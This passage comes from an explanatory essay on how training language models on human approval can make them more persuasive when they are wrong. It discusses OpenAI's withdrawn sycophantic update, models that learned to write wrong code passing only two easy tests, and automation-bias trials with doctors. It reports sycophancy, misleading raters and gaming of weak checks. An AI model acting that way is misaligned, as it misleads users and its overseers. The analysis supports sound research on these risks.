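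A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that the model has become too good at being liked. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than whether users liked the model. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns like theirs, even when the user trial looks good.

The episode is strong evidence that a developer can misread approval, but weaker evidence about convincing explanations, because the problem was mostly agreeableness, not wrong answers with persuasive reasons. OpenAI also changed several things at once, described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and did not publish how often users accepted right and wrong answers from either version. Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for feedback from users has already given deployed models an incentive to mislead people. But they don't think the experiment by Wen and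 colleagues shows much about whether, or how strongly, the same thing happens in ordinary training on paid raters' judgements.

### What automatic checks leave to approval

Developers can combine approval with other checks. Besides correctness, safety and users' approval, OpenAI rewards helpfulness and agreement with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It doesn't say how much each reward counts, or which ones a program scores and which a person or another model scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's training resembles the corrected run rather than the original one.

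A program that checks answers is the strongest of these tools, and Lambert describes developers relying on it more and more. But an automatic check can still reward wrong answers. In the programming task, a program gave out every reward but ran only two easy tests, so the models learned to write wrong code that looked right. Rewarding the models for passing the full set of tests, about 34 per puzzle, improved the code and made the judges better calibrated.

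For questions without a mechanical test, a developer can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. For the sachet question, a pharmacist might require the answer to mention that many sachets contain paracetamol, tell the reader to check the packet, and not say that the combination is safe. A rater who has never studied pharmacy could then mark Output A down. The rubric gives raters an expert's knowledge, but only on the questions the expert foresaw. On points it doesn't cover, raters still favor the more convincing answer.

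A model acting as the judge can read a long document for every output, which a person with three minutes can't. The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues depended on this. Without the document, though, a model judge can check no more than the original reward models could. Model judges also have biases, such as the preference Fein and colleagues found for unhedged wrong answers, or the readiness to agree, which Arnesen and colleagues tried to correct in their judges.

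Developers might also try to detect misleading outputs from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. It did little better than guessing on programs their own models wrote after RLHF. Those models may not have represented the programs as faulty, in which case there was no sign of deception to find.

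The table is a rough guide to what remains once developers use the best check available for each kind of question.

| Question | Best available check | What approval still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A sum, or a program with thorough tests | A program | How the explanation reads |
| A question about a supplied document | A model that reads all of it | Which facts the explanation stresses or leaves out |
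| A common medical or legal question | Experts, or a rubric they wrote | Whatever the experts didn't foresee |
| A recent event | A rater or model that searches the news | Most of the answer, if nobody searches |
| Whether to leave a job or a partner | What happens afterwards, if anyone reports it | Nearly everything |

Towards the bottom of the table, developers also know less about how often the model is right. They can measure its accuracy on sums and programs, where approval matters least, but questions about personal advice may have no agreed right answer. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

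## How much an accepted error costs

People ask chatbots whether to leave a partner and also how to thicken a sauce, but the break-even formula has so far counted every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a user who rejects a right answer and goes wrong loses one unit, while a user who accepts a wrong answer loses k units. More convincing explanations then change users' results by

$$\Delta_k = p \cdot a \cdot (1 - f_1) - k \cdot (1 - p) \cdot b \cdot f_0$$

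The other symbols mean what they did before. In the earlier example, where the model was right 90 per cent of the time, users gained 1.8 points on right answers and lost 0.6 on wrong ones. The net gain falls to zero at k = 3. If an accepted error does more harm than that, the explanations leave users worse off overall, even though they make fewer mistakes.

With the same figures, the model's odds of being right must exceed 3k, so the accuracy required for persuasion rises quickly as errors become more harmful.

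| Cost of an accepted error (k) | Model accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 96.8% |
| 100 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% |

### Pancakes and a drug dose

Two invented cases show the difference. In both, the model is right 99 per cent of the time. More convincing explanations raise acceptance of its right answers from 90 to 95 per cent and of its wrong answers from 40 to 55 per cent. Anyone who rejects an answer finds the right one by looking it up.

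A cook who has run out of bicarbonate of soda asks an AI model whether he can use baking powder instead. The model's answer is to use the same amount, because both release the gas that makes batter rise. That reason is true, but baking powder is much weaker, so his pancakes come out flat. Looking it up would have taken a minute, and he loses ten minutes on the spoiled batch.

A nurse asks an AI model for the dose of a drug she rarely gives. The model sets out the calculation step by step but puts the decimal point one place too far to the right, and she gives ten times the correct dose. Checking the dose in a reference would have taken five minutes. Many wrong doses do no lasting harm, but suppose that, on average, one is as bad as losing the time it takes to do 1,000 checks.

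| Per 10,000 questions | Pancakes | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Checks saved by the more convincing explanations | 510 | 510 |
| Extra wrong answers accepted | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of each accepted error, in checks | 10 | 1,000 |
| Net effect, in checks | +360 | −14,490 |

Together, the nurses save about 42 hours but give 15 more wrong doses. They now accept 55 wrong answers in every 10,000. These errors account for 99 per cent of the total cost, and time spent checking accounts for the rest. For the cooks, the same 55 errors account for about half. The more convincing explanations would be worthwhile for the nurses only if the model were wrong less than about once in 3,000 answers.

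Rejecting a dangerous answer can also help someone who never finds the right one. The woman with the cold is safe from the sachet if she leaves it alone, even if she doesn't know what is in it. For questions like hers, f₀ should be the chance that the person avoids the harm, which is often higher than the chance that they learn the truth.

### Professionals who got wrong advice

Professionals often work where k is high, and they know enough to catch errors that other people would miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how well physicians catch such errors, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's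 recommendations alongside their usual sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave average scores of 73.3 per cent to those with the faulty recommendations and 84.9 per cent to the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time with the faulty recommendations and 90.5 per cent of the time without the errors. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

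If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Physicians using a model that erred in one case out of ten would then lose about 2.8 points on average, and ten times that if the errors fell on cases where k was 10. The trial had no group working without a model, so it measures the loss from errors but can't show whether GPT-4o helped on balance.

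A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light doesn't depend on the explanation, so a more polished explanation can't remove it. But the researchers had planted these errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves.

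*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

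| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures are still relevant to persuasion, because the radiologists were following a suggested category with no argument behind it. A convincing explanation could not have made the inexperienced radiologists much worse, since they rated only a fifth of these mammograms correctly without one. The very experienced radiologists still rated almost half correctly, so their accuracy had the most room to fall.

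False reassurance seems especially hard to resist. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the median reader found 39 per cent of cancers when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, down from 71 per cent. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked less at those cases.

False alarms misled experts less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. Some markings flagged harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of those scans as unremarkable without the markings and 23.3 per cent with them. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 60.0 and 46.7 per cent, and for very experienced readers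 both were 63.3 per cent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. A false alarm may be easier for an expert to reject than a false all-clear because it gives her a particular spot to inspect.

The format of advice also affects how often doctors repeat its errors. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood gave the first one 63 to 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options makes doctors less likely to think of diagnoses that aren't on it.

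Most of these experiments don't show how professionals would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare aided and unaided decisions. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (the figure probably refers to odds), and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Warnings may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians, including experts, who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

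In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF, even though they could run the code. Professional programmers with more than ten minutes might do better.

### Do people check more when more is at stake?

If people check carefully whenever an error would be expensive, high costs partly take care of themselves. A user has good reason to check an answer if

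$$h \cdot d \cdot L > C$$

where h is how likely she thinks it is that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would catch the error, L is what the error would cost her, and C is the cost of the check. In the invented case, a wrong dose costs as much as 1,000 checks and a check always works, so the nurse should check unless she thinks the chance of an error is below one in 1,000. If all nurses did this with a model that they knew to be 99 per cent accurate, they would check every dose, and more convincing explanations would change nothing. The cook should check only if he thinks the chance of an error is above one in ten.

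Approval training can affect three of the four quantities. A convincing explanation lowers h. If it also has no contradictions or visible gaps, it takes more work to check and is less likely to reveal its error.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this kind of cost-benefit account with mazes. A simulated AI named an exit, sometimes the wrong one, and showed some participants its route. Seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in easy mazes. In hard mazes, it made them do so less often, because following a highlighted route took much less effort than solving the maze.

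In one experiment, 114 people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. In another, the route turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, to make errors as obvious as possible. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that people rarely accept an error they can see.

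*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a larger effect of incentives. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles, many with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

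| On puzzles where people consulted the chatbot | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The last two columns apply the signal-detection formulas to the first two. People with the bonus and feedback were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas most of the explanations in earlier experiments mainly changed how readily people agreed. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and feedback together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money. People could also solve many of these puzzles if they tried, since their accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot rose from 42.4 per cent to 64.2 per cent with the bonus and feedback. People given both still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong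 answers.

The results were worse when people knew little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The questions were meant to make the model, Step 3.5 Flash, invent answers, and its advice was nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

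In the third study, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Every question came with a reminder of these payoffs. Accepting an error therefore cost as much as declining a question they would have got right, so k was 1. Participants got 27 per cent right and declined 41 per cent without AI, compared with 16 per cent right and only 8 per cent declined with it. If these percentages are shares of all six questions, the average participant would have lost about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

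The payments had some effect. When money was at stake, people with access to AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether this also happens with advice that is usually right, or record whether participants looked elsewhere for the answer.

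Higher stakes can even lead people to accept more of an AI's errors. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. The disease was mild for one group, with a £1.50 bonus, and life-threatening for the other, with a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The high-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI's help, but it was no more accurate and accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

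In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a picture were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09 for each standard deviation of extra time). In the high-stakes group, the odds ratio was 0.32 times as large, or about 1, so taking longer was not associated with keeping a correct diagnosis. Johnson suggests that people who can't confirm their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure. The groups were small, and the bonus was a single payment for the whole task, which may have given people little reason to take care over each picture.

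Together, the experiments suggest that stakes protect people who can find the error by working harder. People can trace a route through a maze or work out a puzzle again, but those looking at block creatures had little except the AI's judgement to compare with their own. A nurse with a drug reference at hand can check the answer, but a nurse on a ward at night with no reference and nobody to ask is in the same position as the people looking at block creatures. For her, caring more about the answer raises L without raising d, the chance that a check would catch the error.

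### Why the costs may not average out

The calculation so far adds up gains and losses across many questions, which assumes that many minutes saved can make up for a few bad errors. That is reasonable if errors are scattered and recoverable, but a widely used model can make the same error for everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can safely take two particular remedies together, and the model is wrong on 1 per cent of such questions. If each answer were wrong independently, about ten people would get a wrong answer, and very rarely more than 20. If the model gives everyone the same answer, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 people get a wrong answer, and otherwise nobody does. The average is ten wrong answers in both cases. But a local hospital can treat ten poisonings much more easily than 1,000, so the harm can grow faster than the number of wrong answers.

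The one advantage of shared errors is that a developer who learns of one can correct it for everybody. But someone has to notice the error first, and the earlier example of ten readers shows how much a polished explanation can reduce the chance that anyone does.

A second opinion from another model may not help either. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all gave wrong answers to a film question used by Marcoccia and colleagues about what vehicle a character drives, although they were often right on the other questions. If they had given different wrong answers, the disagreement might have warned a user who asked all three, but none of the answers would have been correct.

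Some harms also can't be undone. The cook can make another batch, but a patient who has died can't be brought back, however many checks were saved. Repeated risks also add up for a single user. A person who takes a one-in-1,000 risk of permanent injury every week for ten years has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being injured, even though each decision looked safe enough.

Errors may also cluster in the cases where they cost most. If e is the rate of accepted errors on a type of question and k is the cost of each one, the average harm is

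$$E[e \cdot k] = E[e] \cdot E[k] + \text{Cov}(e, k)$$

Multiplying the average error rate by the average cost leaves out the last term, which is positive when errors are more common on questions where they cost more. The next table gives invented figures.

| | Routine questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 95% | 5% |
| Accepted errors | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of each error | 10 | 1,000 |
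| Harm per 100 questions of both kinds | 9.5 | 1,000 |

People accept an error on just under 2 per cent of all questions, and the average harm from an error across question types is about 60. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 116 per 100 questions. The actual harm is about 1,010, nearly nine times as much, and almost all of it comes from the hard questions.

Some evidence suggests that people are easier to mislead on hard cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on difficult cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Neither finding shows that the difficult cases were also the most dangerous. Difficult cases in medicine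 may often be dangerous too, but an easily recognized heart attack is more dangerous than a puzzling but harmless rash.

### When refusing right advice is the costly mistake

Defenders of persuasion can reply that rejecting a correct diagnosis can kill a patient too. Spitzer and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Most of those errors presumably involve no language model, so good advice has a lot of room to help.

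Their experiment suggests that the two mistakes can be equally common. By the earlier figures, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning would reject a right diagnosis in five to seven cases out of 100 and accept a wrong one in about six. The cases ranged from cancer that had spread to the brain to rare infections, so rejecting a right diagnosis could be as bad as accepting a wrong one. If k is 1, the case for more convincing explanations would be as strong as it was before costs were considered.

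Sometimes k is far below 1. Suppose a man's face droops on one side and his arm goes weak. He asks a chatbot, which tells him that this could be a stroke and that he should call an ambulance. If that is right and he decides to sleep it off, he may lose the hours in which treatment works best. If it is wrong and he calls, he wastes an evening and an ambulance crew's time. If the wasted evening costs a hundredth as much as the untreated stroke, then k is 0.01, and with the figures used for the first table a more convincing warning would help as long as the model was right more than about 3 per cent of the time. (People who get many false warnings may stop heeding them, so in practice the threshold is higher.)

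Now suppose the chatbot had told him he probably slept on a nerve and should rest his arm. If he rejects this advice and it is right, he wastes the evening, but if he accepts it and it is wrong, he may be disabled for life. The greater harm now comes from accepting an error, so k is 100, and the model would have to be right 99.7 per cent of the time before making the reassurance more convincing did any good. An approval reward strengthens the warning and the reassurance alike unless raters consider what happens to someone who believes each of them, and a frightened user may well give the thumbs-up to the reassurance.
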